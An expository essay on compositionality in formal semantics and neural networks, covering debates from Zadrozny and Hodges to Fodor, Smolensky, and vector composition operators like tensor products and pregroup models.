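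Lappin and Zadrozny answered in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000) that semanticists since Montague have routinely replaced simple meanings with functions, for example by letting a name stand for a set of sets instead of a person. They also denied that the identity map is comparable, because it contains no meanings and we need m itself to get them back, whereas the table for "seas" contains SEA. This is a fair reply about the identity map, but it does not work against Westerståhl's pairs, which also contain the original meanings.

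Westerståhl's main objection is that the new map gives synonyms different meanings only to make the equation true. The original map failed because "seas" and "oceans" meant the same while "high seas" and "high oceans" did not, so the new map gives "seas" and "oceans" different meanings.

Lappin and Zadrozny respond by distinguishing two senses of "synonym". In the weaker sense, synonyms are expressions to which m gives the same meaning. In the stronger sense, they must also be interchangeable in every larger expression. "Seas" and "oceans" are synonyms only in the weaker sense, and no compositional map could give them the same value while giving "high seas" and "high oceans" different values. Lappin and Zadrozny offer a theorem that a variant of μ gives the same value to synonyms in the stronger sense. The variant replaces the expression's spelling in the first row of each table with an end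 marker, so "seas → SEA" and "oceans → SEA" both become "end → SEA".

This variant fails on the small language above. The tables for "seas" and "oceans" are now identical, so the table for "high" would have to give two different results for the same input. A table records what can follow an expression but not what can precede it, so the variant merges some expressions that are not interchangeable.

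Hodges's Fregean construction avoids this, because it gives two expressions the same value exactly when they are interchangeable everywhere. Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl (2020), in *Compositionality in Context*, point out that it works even when every expression already has a meaning but the map from expressions to meanings is not compositional. "Seas" and "oceans" then have different values, strong synonyms have the same value, and we can still recover the original meanings from the values. So Lappin and Zadrozny were right that a compositional encoding can respect strong synonymy, although their own construction does not always provide one.

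When we apply Hodges's construction to digit counts, the new meaning of a sum is its value, up to the choice of labels. This is the repair we made earlier by common sense. Two sums with the same value are always interchangeable, while two with different values never are, because we can always add a number that takes the larger value up to a power of ten and leaves the smaller one short of it. For example, adding 3 to 5 and 7 gives 8 and 10, which have different digit counts. Zadrozny's tables and Westerståhl's pairs would also make digit count recoverable from a compositional map, but they would give "two plus three" and "one plus four" different meanings, and the digit counts provide no reason to do so.

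The vacuity theorem is therefore true but weaker than its name suggests. Some compositional map always encodes m, but m itself may not be compositional, and the encoding then has to add information that m left out. *Compositionality is not the problem* (1998) proposes limiting this added information by combining the principle with its converse, under which expressions that make the same contribution to the sentences containing them should have the same meaning. This would exclude the tables and pairs for any language with interchangeable expressions.

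### Fixing some meanings in advance

The definition rules out more when we already know what some complex expressions mean. Westerståhl discusses an example by Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" and "it isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in the same circumstances. But if the next sentence is "he whistles", "he" can refer to the walking man only when it follows the first sentence. So if the meaning of a sentence is just the set of circumstances in which it is true, no operator can give both two-sentence texts the right meanings. Groenendijk and Stokhof responded with a dynamic semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence includes its effect on what later pronouns can refer to. They also changed the meanings to save compositionality, but we learn something about pronouns from the change.

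Whether the exact definition rules anything out depends on which meanings we fix. Pelletier reports a 1999 result by Josh Dever that if we fix only the meanings of sentences, a compositional theory is always available, because the words can carry hidden information about how they combine. Every row after the first in the table for "high" is an example of this. Fixing the meanings of words as well can make a compositional theory impossible. But if even one word may carry hidden information, compositionality places no constraint on the sentences that contain it.

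Hidden information helps with quotation only if it separates every pair of sentences. Suppose a language can quote its sentences and describe their spelling, and that sentences with different truth values have different meanings. Westerståhl shows that the map is then compositional only if no two sentences have the same meaning. Any two synonymous sentences would cause the same problem as "Cicero" and "Tully".

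Deciding in advance what kind of thing a meaning should be can also make compositionality impossible. Peter Cameron and Wilfrid Hodges (2001) showed this by a counting argument for independence-friendly logic, Jaakko Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu's extension of first-order logic. In this logic, one can say that for every x there is a y, chosen without knowing x, such that y = x. This is not true if there are two or more things to choose from. Hintikka explained truth for whole sentences with a game in which players may not know about earlier moves. His explanation leaves open what to assign to a part such as "there is a y, chosen without knowing x, such that y = x".

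In ordinary first-order logic, the meaning of a formula can be the set of assignments that make it true. This does not work for the formula about y. In a model with two elements, 1 and 2, we can choose 1 for y if x can only be 1, and 2 if x can only be 2, so the obvious set for the formula is {1, 2}. But "x = x" has the same set, and "for every x, x = x" is true, whereas the sentence about y is not true. Hodges solved the problem in 1997 by evaluating formulas on sets of assignments, now known as teams. The formula about y holds on the teams {1} and {2} but not on {1, 2}, because no single y matches both values, while "x = x" holds on all three. The meaning of a formula is then the set of teams on which it holds.

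Cameron and Hodges showed that no compositional map that agrees with the game on the truth of sentences can use sets of assignments as the values of formulas. Such a map must give two formulas different values if swapping them can change whether a sentence is true. A model with n elements has only 2ⁿ sets of assignments for one variable, but Baltag and colleagues report that for every n ≥ 2, some model with n elements requires more than 2ⁿ values.

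In Hodges's team semantics, every formula holds on the empty team, and a formula that holds on a team also holds on all its subsets. For one variable and two elements, 5 sets of teams meet these conditions, compared with 4 sets of assignments. For three elements the numbers are 19 and 8, and for four they are 167 and 16. Cameron and Hodges describe a six-element model with nearly eight million inequivalent formulas in one variable, but only 64 sets of assignments.

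Both constraints are necessary for this result. If meanings can be sets of teams, Hodges's semantics is compositional. If the map only has to agree with ordinary first-order logic, Baltag and colleagues point out that it can give every formula outside that logic the same new value, which is compositional but useless. Hintikka's claim that the logic has no compositional semantics is false in general, but true if meanings have to be sets of assignments.

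### Restricting the operators

Limiting the operators also gives the principle content. According to Pelletier, Peter Pagin has suggested that they should be computable, or even that any normal person should be able to compute them. Requiring computability excludes some maps. Suppose a rule turns a number word into a sentence that is true exactly when the computer program with that number eventually stops. The map from these sentences to truth values is compositional, because the number settles whether the sentence is true, but Alan Turing proved that no program can compute this for every number.

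Requiring computability does not exclude Zadrozny's encoding, however, because Zadrozny proved that μ is computable whenever m and the set of expressions are. The requirement also permits simple but absurd rules. In one of Pelletier's examples, "my house is large" has its usual meaning, but "yellow" always describes the speaker's favourite pet, so "my house is yellow" means that the speaker's turtle is yellow.

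Zadrozny himself proposes restricting operators to a smaller class, such as the polynomials, which use only addition, multiplication and fixed numbers. For example, a rule that writes a digit D after a numeral N, as when 51 and 2 make 512, has the operator 10N + D. Another rule writes the digit in front, so that 5 and 12 make 512. If numerals can start with zero, this rule has no operator at all, because "5" and "05" mean the same, but putting 1 in front of them gives "15" and "105", which do not. If numerals can't start with zero, the rule does have an operator, which multiplies the digit by a power of ten that depends on the length of N, and then adds N.

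No polynomial can do this. Suppose one could, and let the digit in front be 1. When N has k digits, the polynomial must return 10ᵏ + N. If k is large enough, there are more k-digit numerals than the polynomial's degree, which is enough to determine the polynomial completely, so it must return 10ᵏ + N for every N. But then it is wrong when N has k + 1 digits, because the correct result is 10ᵏ⁺¹ + N.

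Some polynomial of high enough degree will fit any meanings we assign to a finite list of numerals, so the degree needs a limit too. If the degree is limited to one, three numerals are enough to reject the rule that adds a digit to the front of a numeral. Since 1 and 2 make 12, and 1 and 5 make 15, the operator must add 10 to N whenever the digit is 1. It then gives 22 for 1 and 12, instead of 112.

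A more common restriction in linguistics is to combine meanings only by function application, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Lewis. If "Caesar" stands for a man and "conquered Gaul" for a function from individuals to truth values, the sentence gets its truth value by applying the function to the man. This restriction excludes phrases in which neither part has a meaning that applies to the other. For example, if "male" and "cat" both stand for sets of individuals, the semantics cannot form their intersection. "Male" could instead stand for a function from sets to sets. But if we can change word meanings like this without limit, the restriction excludes nothing, because Zadrozny's μ uses only function application.

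Paul Pietroski prefers a fairly uniform rule of conjunction. Conjunction ignores order, so it cannot by itself distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", and the parts must indicate who is chasing whom. Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer allow a small stock of rules and treat each addition as a drawback of the theory. This discourages adding a special rule for each awkward construction but does not forbid it.

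Type-driven semantics divides meanings into types, such as individuals, truth values and functions between them, and the types of the parts determine how they combine. Two syntactic rules therefore cannot combine the same meanings in different ways. The language of sums with separate rules for "plus" and "times" breaks this requirement. Both rules combine two numbers, so "two plus three" and "two times three" would have to mean the same. We can fix this by treating "plus" and "times" as words with their own meanings. "Plus" can then take 3 and return the function that adds 3, which applies to 2. Syntax becomes less important, and the speaker only needs to know the words and a few general ways of combining types.

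All these restrictions still allow different languages to use different operators. Zoltán Szabó's example of Crypto-English shows why this might matter. Crypto-English has the same words and grammar as English, and almost all its expressions have their English meanings. But it swaps the meanings of "elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul", along with those of any synonyms of these two sentences. The swap leaves the same expressions synonymous, so if English passes the substitution test, Crypto-English does too. Yet it seems wrong to say that the words and structure of "elephants are grey" determine its meaning in Crypto-English, since they are the same in English, where the sentence means something else.

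If all possible human languages must share one set of operations, English and Crypto-English cannot both be possible human languages. Either one alone would satisfy this requirement, so it does not determine which to exclude.

The lookup table is even harder to avoid with vectors, because two long lists of numbers are almost never exactly equal, so a network's representations usually have no synonyms to test. Andreas proves that if every input has its own derivation tree, some operator reproduces all the vectors without error. This operator combines the vectors for "blue" and "square" into whatever vector the network produces for a blue square, and does the same for every other pair. The proof also requires different parts to have different vectors. If "blue" and "navy" had exactly the same vector but blue squares and navy squares did not, no operator could produce both. Such coincidences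 are rare, so even a network with random weights would normally pass the exact test. Andreas therefore insists on choosing a restricted operator class, which is a set of allowed operators, before measuring how compositional a network is. Some of Andreas's experiments fix the operator completely, for example as vector addition, and others fix only its form and learn its parameters from the data.

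## Why do neural representations need an approximate version?

Restricting the operator class stops a lookup table from passing the test, but it also makes almost every trained network fail. Suppose a network represents four phrases with two numbers each:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1.0, 2.1) | (3.1, 2.0) |
| blue | (0.9, 0.0) | (3.0, 0.3) |

Replacing "circle" with "square" adds 2.1 to the first number, and replacing "blue" with "red" adds about 2 to the second. The network seems to have one direction for shape and another for colour.

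This network passes if the operator is a lookup table, but so does a scrambled network that swaps the vectors for "blue circle" and "blue square".

Now suppose the operator must be addition, but we can still choose any word vectors. "Red circle" and "blue square" together use each of the four words once, as do "red square" and "blue circle", so the two pairs of phrase vectors must have the same sum. In the table the sums are (4.0, 2.4) and (4.0, 2.0), so no word vectors reproduce all four phrase vectors. The same is true of the scrambled network, where the sums are (1.9, 2.1) and (6.1, 2.3).

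The exact test gives the two networks the same result in both cases, but their errors under addition are very different. If "blue" is (0, 0), "red" is (0.1, 1.9), "circle" is (0.9, 0.1) and "square" is (3.0, 0.2), the sum of the word vectors is only 0.1 away from each phrase vector in the original network. For the scrambled network, the average distance is at least 1.05 whatever word vectors we choose. A useful test therefore needs a tolerance as well as a restricted operator class. With addition and a tolerance of 0.2, the original network passes and the scrambled one fails. The tolerance should be set relative to the spread of the vectors, because dividing every vector by 100 would also divide the errors by 100.

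Addition is even less likely to hold exactly in a larger network. With ten colours and ten shapes, it requires 81 independent conditions like the one above, and each has to hold for every number in the vectors. Vectors of 1,000 numbers therefore give 81,000 equations. Training starts from random weights and usually stops when the network's outputs are good enough, and nothing in this process makes so many equations hold exactly. The exceptions are networks designed to satisfy them, such as one that represents a phrase by adding its word vectors.

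### Idioms, contexts and pictures

Language itself does not always fit a simple operator. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who are among the best-known defenders of compositional thought, leave room for exceptions. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they require a word to make only "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression that contains it. The usual meanings of "kicked" and "bucket", for example, are little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died.

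They suspect that people overestimate how often context changes a word's meaning. "Chicken" refers to an animal in "feed the chicken" and to food in "chicken to eat", but if "feed the" could make a word for food refer to an animal, we would also say "feed the veal". So "chicken" probably has two meanings, which the exact definition can treat as two primitives. Idioms are harder to explain this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the arguments from productivity and systematicity cannot rule out isolated exceptions, since people may understand a few expressions without combining the meanings of their parts.

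With a restricted operator, one idiom is enough to make a code fail the exact test. Andreas wants a measure on which a code with a few exceptions, or a little noise, still scores well, and an average error allows this. But the average does not distinguish exceptions from noise. If 99 phrases fit exactly and one idiom misses by 5, the average error is 0.05, the same as if all 100 phrases missed by 0.05.

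The homomorphism equation also assumes that each part has one vector. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, this is true only at the input, where each word or piece of a word starts with a fixed vector. The network then updates these vectors with a mechanism called attention, described in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024). At each position, the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values from all positions, which gives the result for that position.

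Suppose the values are (2, 2) for "coffee", (0, 4) for "cup" and (4, 0) for "can". With a weight of ¾ on its own value and ¼ on its neighbour's, the new vector for "coffee" is (1.5, 2.5) next to "cup" and (2.5, 1.5) next to "can". We have to decide which vector counts as the vector of "coffee" before we can test the equation.

The input vector for "coffee" is the same in every sentence, but it leaves out everything the later layers do. We could instead run "coffee" through the network on its own, average its vectors over many sentences, or fit a vector to the phrases as Andreas does. Each choice can give a different error. Taking the vector from inside the phrase can make the test too easy. The vector (1.5, 2.5) already shows that the neighbour was "cup", so an operator could work out the whole phrase from it alone. A transformer produces one vector for each position and none for the phrase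 as a whole, so we also have to choose a vector for the phrase, such as the last one or the average.

Pictures cause the opposite problem, in which one derivation tree has many vectors. Two photographs of red circles may differ in size, position and lighting, so a network will usually give them different vectors, say (1.0, 2.1) and (1.2, 1.9). If the derivation tree records only "red" and "circle", every operator fails the exact test, even a lookup table, because it can return only one vector for that pair. The best single vector is the midpoint, (1.1, 2.0), which is 0.14 away from each. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* calls this leftover error the "ineffability" of a representation, the part that discrete symbols cannot describe.

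We could reduce the error by adding size and position to the derivation tree. But if we add details until every picture has its own tree, the lookup table can pass again. So before measuring anything, we must also choose how much detail to include.

Finally, researchers often want to know which of two networks is more compositional, or whether one network becomes more compositional as it learns. Andreas follows an image classifier through training and compares its errors at different times. The classifier would almost certainly have failed an exact test each time.

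### Do the parts have to be inside the whole?

The approximate version also bears on an older dispute about whether neural networks can explain thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple connected units. They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B", written A&B. In the connectionist machine, one node stands for A&B, and exciting it excites another node that stands for A. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it has written something of the form P&Q, it also writes P. The expression A&B on the tape contains the expression A, but the node for A&B does not contain the node for A, even though the label "A&B" contains "A".

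They argue that only the classical machine explains why thought, like language, is systematic. If the thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John were separate nodes, a person could have one without the other, just as someone can learn only a single page of a phrase book.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper has a version of the homomorphism equation in a footnote. If s maps expressions to physical states of the brain, they want something like

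$$s(P\&Q) = B(s(P), s(Q)),$$

where B is a way of physically combining two states. The same B has to apply at every level, so it combines A with B and then combines A&B with C. But the equation is not enough for them. The states of the parts must be physically present in the state of the whole, and they must cause what the system does next. The map from sums to their values satisfies the homomorphism equation, but the number 5 does not contain 2 or 3.

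Placing the earlier word vectors for "red", (0.1, 1.9), and "circle", (0.9, 0.1), side by side gives (0.1, 1.9, 0.9, 0.1), which contains both. Adding them gives (1.0, 2.0), which contains neither and is also the sum of many other pairs. Both operations could satisfy the equation exactly, but only the first keeps the word vectors as literal parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn want.

They also object to representing a thought as a set of features such as "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would have the same features as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Summing one vector per feature has the same problem, because a sum does not record which features belong together. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two thoughts, but the number of features would then approach the number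 of sentences.

Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, replies that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not apply to networks that spread each concept over many units. He uses an example that Pylyshyn had suggested in a 1984 debate. To find a network's representation of coffee, he subtracts its vector for a cup without coffee from its vector for a cup with coffee. If the units stand for simple features, the upright container with a handle cancels out, leaving features that include hot liquid, a burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain.

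The last feature belongs to neither coffee nor cups alone, so Smolensky calls the decomposition "quite approximate". The decomposition also depends on context, because subtracting the vector for an empty can from the vector for a can of coffee would leave a different coffee vector. Smolensky still thinks the coffee vectors are similar enough to do roughly the job that identical copies of a symbol do in a classical system.

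A single subtraction cannot test this. The vector for a cup with coffee is always the vector for an empty cup plus the difference between them, even if the network's vectors are random. We learn something only by comparing containers:

$$v(\text{cup with coffee}) - v(\text{empty cup}) \approx v(\text{can with coffee}) - v(\text{empty can}).$$

With an equals sign, this would be the same condition that the coloured shapes failed. Smolensky's view needs the approximate sign, perhaps with a generous tolerance, because he expects the patterns for coffee in different containers to be "quite different". On this view, the parts' patterns can overlap across the same units instead of having their own places in the vector, as long as later processing can use what they have in common.

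Smolensky also proposed tensor products, which combine each constituent with its role before adding the results, so that John as lover and John as loved have different but related vectors. Fodor (1997) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. He and other critics held that such vectors have no separate constituents that could cause anything, and that constituent structure therefore cannot explain the network's systematicity.

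The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the debate as mainly about whether thoughts have meaningful parts and whether those parts make the same contribution wherever they occur. It also notes that a representation can be compositional without being like a language. Smolensky's vectors could therefore satisfy an approximate homomorphism even if Fodor is right that they have no literal parts.

An exact homomorphism also doesn't guarantee systematicity. A grammar that lets only "John" be a subject and only "Mary" and "Jane" be objects produces "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Its meaning map can still be compositional, because the equation applies only to expressions that the grammar produces. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa with the general point that compositional representations need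 not be systematic, which makes systematicity a problem for classical theories too. Goodale and Mascarenhas discuss a similar grammar in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), but answer that it needs an extra restriction, whereas a symbolic system without such restrictions is systematic by default.

### The dispute since large language models

In their survey, Russin and colleagues present Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. Either networks cannot match people's compositional behaviour, or they match it only by implementing a classical system and so offer no rival explanation. They conclude that modern networks can plausibly match the behaviour. They also report the philosopher David Chalmers's objection that the argument, if it worked, would show that even a network implementing a classical system could not be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that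 a network can implement such a system, but their argument relies on features which that network would also have.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, while most benchmarks only check outputs. A network may pass a benchmark with a trick that needs no structured representations, or it may have structured representations and fail because a later component cannot use them. They therefore want researchers to examine representations as well as behaviour. They add that a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome the original challenge.

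Goodale and Mascarenhas set a harder standard, because they want an explanation of why systematic minds are systematic. They imagine a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table can store all four, and may even be the most efficient way to do so. But if every speaker knows all four, the table does not explain why nobody knows only three. They also tested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and found that it often failed to behave systematically. This is evidence against that model and its training method, but not against every network. The philosopher Raphaël Millière disagrees with them. In a talk abstract from the Australian National University, he argues that deep learning has shown the classical dilemma is false, and that networks can generalise compositionally, as people do, without built-in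 symbolic rules or discrete constituents.

Approximate homomorphisms can make part of this dispute measurable. McCoy (2025) describes the hypothesis that trained networks have tensor-product structure without being designed to. Researchers can test this by fitting tensor products to a network's vectors and measuring how closely they match. A close match would support Smolensky's idea that vectors can carry constituents without storing them side by side. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still ask whether this structure causes the network's behaviour. To answer that, researchers would have to change the constituents inside the network and see whether its outputs change accordingly.

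## Which operators can combine vectors, and what does each one force?

Tensor products are one of several operators that researchers have proposed for combining vectors. To compare them, we can ask which equations each operator satisfies, because under an exact homomorphism these equations make expressions synonymous. Addition, for example, satisfies x + y = y + x. If addition is the operator for a rule F, then

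$$m(F(a,b)) = m(a)+m(b) = m(b)+m(a) = m(F(b,a)),$$

so swapping the two parts never changes the vector. The same argument works for any operator and any equation, as long as both sides of the equation correspond to expressions of the language.

Vector addition is commutative, which suits the language of sums, where "two plus three" and "three plus two" should mean the same, but suits English less well. If "dog" is (2, 1), "bites" is (0, 3) and "man" is (1, 0), then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are both (3, 4). Addition is also associative, so the sum doesn't depend on bracketing either. Quigley (2024), in *A Vector Logic for Extensional Formal Semantics*, makes this point with "the student read the book". Its words have 60 different orders, each with 14 bracketings, and all 840 trees have the same sum.

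### Marking the two positions

To keep the order, we can multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them:

$$G(x,y) = Ax + By.$$

A matrix replaces each number in a vector with a weighted sum of all the vector's numbers. In a simple case, A leaves the left vector unchanged, B doubles the right one, and the results are added. If the tree joins the verb to its object first, "bites man" is (0, 3) + 2(1, 0) = (2, 3), and "dog bites man" is (2, 1) + 2(2, 3) = (6, 7). The same steps give (9, 10) for "man bites dog".

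To tell subjects from objects, A must differ from B² as well as from B. Suppose B swaps the two numbers instead of doubling them. "Dog bites" and "bites dog" still differ, but "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both become (6, 1), because the operator applies A to the subject and B twice to the object, and swapping twice changes nothing.

With vectors of 300 numbers, the two matrices contain 180,000 numbers in total, which all words share. The main limitation is that the words never interact. Each word contributes its own vector, multiplied by the matrices on its path down the tree, and the whole is the sum of these contributions. It follows that

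$$v(\text{Ann likes Ann}) + v(\text{Bob likes Bob}) = v(\text{Ann likes Bob}) + v(\text{Bob likes Ann}).$$

Now suppose Ann and Bob each like only themselves. Then we can't tell whether a sentence is true by checking whether a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector exceeds some threshold. The weighted sums for the two true sentences add up to the same total as those for the two false ones, so the true sentences can't both be above the threshold while the false ones are both below it.

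### Multiplying instead of adding

The simplest operator that makes words interact is the elementwise product, which Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata studied alongside addition in 2008. It multiplies the first numbers of the two vectors, then the second numbers, and so on. "Dog bites" is then (2 × 0, 1 × 3) = (0, 3). Like addition, the elementwise product is commutative and associative, so it loses order and bracketing. A zero in either vector also erases the other vector's number in that position, so "bites man" is (0, 0), as is every longer phrase that contains it.

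If the vectors contain only zeros and ones, this operator computes the intersection of two sets. That works well for "red circle", where order hardly matters, but not for "fake gun", because a fake gun is not a gun.

Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli dealt with such cases in 2010 by representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices. An adjective then acts on the noun by matrix multiplication. Suppose the first number measures how dangerous something is and the second how dangerous it looks, with "gun" at (3, 3) and "knife" at (2, 1). "Fake" can be the matrix that sets the first number to zero and keeps the second:

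$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

No single vector for "fake" could do this by addition, since adding (−3, 0) is right for the gun but gives the knife a danger of −1. Matrices can also distinguish an "alleged former thief" from a "former alleged thief", because the order of multiplication matters. The matrix for "fake" still makes some phrases synonymous, since any two things that look equally dangerous have the same vector after it is applied.

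Representing adjectives as matrices makes the lexicon much larger. A noun needs 300 numbers and an adjective needs 90,000. The adjective's numbers must be fitted from examples of that adjective with different nouns, so an adjective with no examples can't be given a matrix.

### Binding words to roles

Smolensky's tensor products separate a word from the role it plays. The tensor product x ⊗ r is the table of all products of a number in x with a number in r. If the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1), we get

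$$\text{dog}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{man}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{man}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{dog}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column contains the agent and the second the patient, so we can recover each exactly by multiplying the table by its role vector. Other role vectors work too, but if they aren't orthogonal, multiplying by one returns a mix of both fillers. For example, if the patient role is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by the agent role returns "dog" plus 0.6 times "man". As long as neither role vector is a multiple of the other, we can still recover each filler exactly by multiplying by a different vector.

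Tensor products force very few synonyms, but their size grows with the depth of the tree. When a clause fills a role in a larger clause, its whole table has to be multiplied by another role vector. With 300 numbers per word and two per role, one level takes 600 numbers and ten levels take 307,200.

Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, discuss an earlier proposal by Clark and Stephen Pulman that multiplies everything together:

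$$(\text{John}\otimes\text{subj})\otimes\text{likes}\otimes(\text{Mary}\otimes\text{obj}).$$

With the same sizes, representing this sentence takes 108 million numbers. A sentence with a different structure has a table of a different shape, so we can't directly measure how similar the two sentences are.

In the 1990s Tony Plate proposed circular convolution, which keeps the size fixed. It takes the table x ⊗ y and adds up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges:

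$$z_k=\sum_j x_j\,y_{k-j}.$$

The result has as many numbers as x. To see what this costs, let "dog" be (2, 1, 0), "man" (1, 0, 0), the agent role (0, 1, 0) and the patient role (0, 0, 1). Convolving with the agent role moves every number one place to the right, and convolving with the patient role moves it two places, so

$$\text{dog}*\text{agent}+\text{man}*\text{patient}=(0,2,1)+(0,0,1)=(0,2,2).$$

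To find the agent, we move every entry back one place and get (2, 2, 0), which is "dog" plus some noise from "man". The result is 1 away from "dog" and about 2.2 away from "man", so choosing the nearest known word gives the right answer. Plate intended recovery to be approximate, since a short vector cannot store a whole table exactly. Longer vectors reduce the noise, and more role bindings increase it.

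Convolution is also commutative and associative. This does no harm in a sentence without nested clauses, where each product contains one word and one role. But when clauses are nested, the patient within the agent clause gets the same role vector as the agent within the patient clause. "That Ann likes Bob proves that Carl likes Dan" then has the same vector as "that Ann likes Carl proves that Bob likes Dan". Shuffling the numbers of one input in a fixed way before convolving avoids this.

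### Learning the operator

The products above are all bilinear maps, so each has the form W(x ⊗ y) for some fixed matrix W. For example, the elementwise product keeps only the diagonal of the table x ⊗ y, and convolution sums the table's wrapped diagonals. One can therefore learn W from data instead of choosing it. With 300 numbers per vector, W has 300 × 90,000 entries, or 27 million.

Even a learned bilinear map has to satisfy some equations, including

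$$G(x+x',\,y)=G(x,y)+G(x',y).$$

If the vector for "bank" is halfway between a vector for river banks and one for financial banks, then the vector for "muddy bank" must be halfway between the vectors for a muddy river bank and a muddy financial bank. Combining "bank" with "muddy" under this operator therefore cannot select the river sense and drop the financial one.

A small neural network can avoid this restriction. A simple version computes tanh(Ax + By + c) and multiplies the result by another matrix. The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, which lets the effect of one word depend on the other. In general, no equation holds for all choices of the weights, so we cannot predict from the form of the network which expressions it will map to the same vector.

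### Letting the grammar choose the operation

Coecke and colleagues use grammatical types to decide how to combine words. A noun has type n and a sentence has type s. A transitive verb has the type nʳ s nˡ, meaning that it produces a sentence when it has one noun on its left and another on its right. Two cancellation rules, n nʳ → 1 and nˡ n → 1, reduce "John likes Mary" to a sentence:

$$n\,(n^r\,s\,n^l)\,n \;\to\; s.$$

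In this system, which the mathematician Joachim Lambek called a pregroup grammar, a string is grammatical if its types reduce to s. The model assigns a vector space N to n and a vector space S to s. The verb is then a three-way table in N ⊗ S ⊗ N, and each cancellation becomes an inner product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The k-th number in the sentence vector is

$$\sum_{i,j}\text{John}_i\;\text{likes}_{ikj}\;\text{Mary}_j.$$

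Coecke and colleagues first work this out for truth values. They use one dimension per person and let S have a single dimension, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose there are two men and two women, and "likes" is this table:

| | Mary | Sue |
|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 |
| Bill | 1 | 1 |

John and Mary are both (1, 0). The sum has four terms, one for each cell, and only the term for John and Mary is nonzero: 1×1×1 + 1×0×0 + 0×1×1 + 0×1×0 = 1, so the sentence is true. Since the verb is a table, it can store any pattern, including one in which people like only themselves.

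S can also have more dimensions. In another example from Coecke and colleagues, liking is three quarters loving and one quarter hating. If "John loves Mary" is (1, 0) and "John hates Mary" is (0, 1), then "John likes Mary" is (¾, ¼). "Does not" swaps the two numbers, so "John does not like Mary" is (¼, ¾). These sentences have different grammatical structures, but we can compare them because their vectors are in the same space. Coecke and colleagues give the similarity between liking and loving as ¾, and between liking and not liking as ⅜. Their definition of similarity also divides by the vectors' lengths, which would raise these values to 0.95 and 0.6.

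In general, the meaning of a sentence is a linear function of the tensor product of its words' meanings (Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette, 2011, *A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations*). Sentence vectors stay the same size however long the sentence is, but verb representations are large. If the noun space N and the sentence space S both have 300 dimensions, a transitive verb needs 27 million numbers, and a verb like "give", which takes a third noun, needs 8.1 billion.

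This model is usually described mathematically as a functor. A category consists of objects and arrows, where one arrow can follow another. In the grammar, the objects are types and the arrows are reductions. In linear algebra, the objects are vector spaces and the arrows are linear maps. A functor maps objects to objects and arrows to arrows, so that combining two arrows and mapping the result gives the same arrow as mapping each one and combining their images. This is the homomorphism condition again, applied to the steps of a derivation. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) defines a language model as syntactically compositional if it first maps a text to its parse and then maps the parse to a meaning. Such a model must also give meanings to fragments like "to the park".

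Coecke and colleagues themselves pair each vector space with a grammatical type. Quigley (2026), in *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics*, describes the model as a functor but objects that pregroups merge different parses, because they allow at most one arrow between any two types. The earlier phrase "big dogs and cats" shows the problem. If "big" has type n nˡ and "and" has type nʳ n nˡ, the whole phrase has the type

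$$(n\,n^l)\;n\;(n^r\,n\,n^l)\;n.$$

We can cancel "big" with "dogs" first, or "dogs" with "and". Both reductions end in n, so a pregroup treats them as the same arrow, and a functor would have to map them to the same linear map. But the inner products in the two reductions give different maps unless N has only one dimension. The functor must therefore start from a category that records which types cancelled with which. This doesn't undermine the whole approach, since *Concrete Sentence Spaces for Compositional Distributional Models of Meaning* (2011) notes that pregroups are convenient but not essential.

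### Does a homomorphism connect logic to word vectors?

Quigley's 2024 paper makes a larger claim, that there is a homomorphism between ordinary truth-based semantics and the vector semantics of learned word meanings. The construction gives every entity its own basis vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. True is (1, 0) and false is (0, 1). For any function f in the logical model, such as the one that says who is asleep, the theorem provides an operation on vectors:

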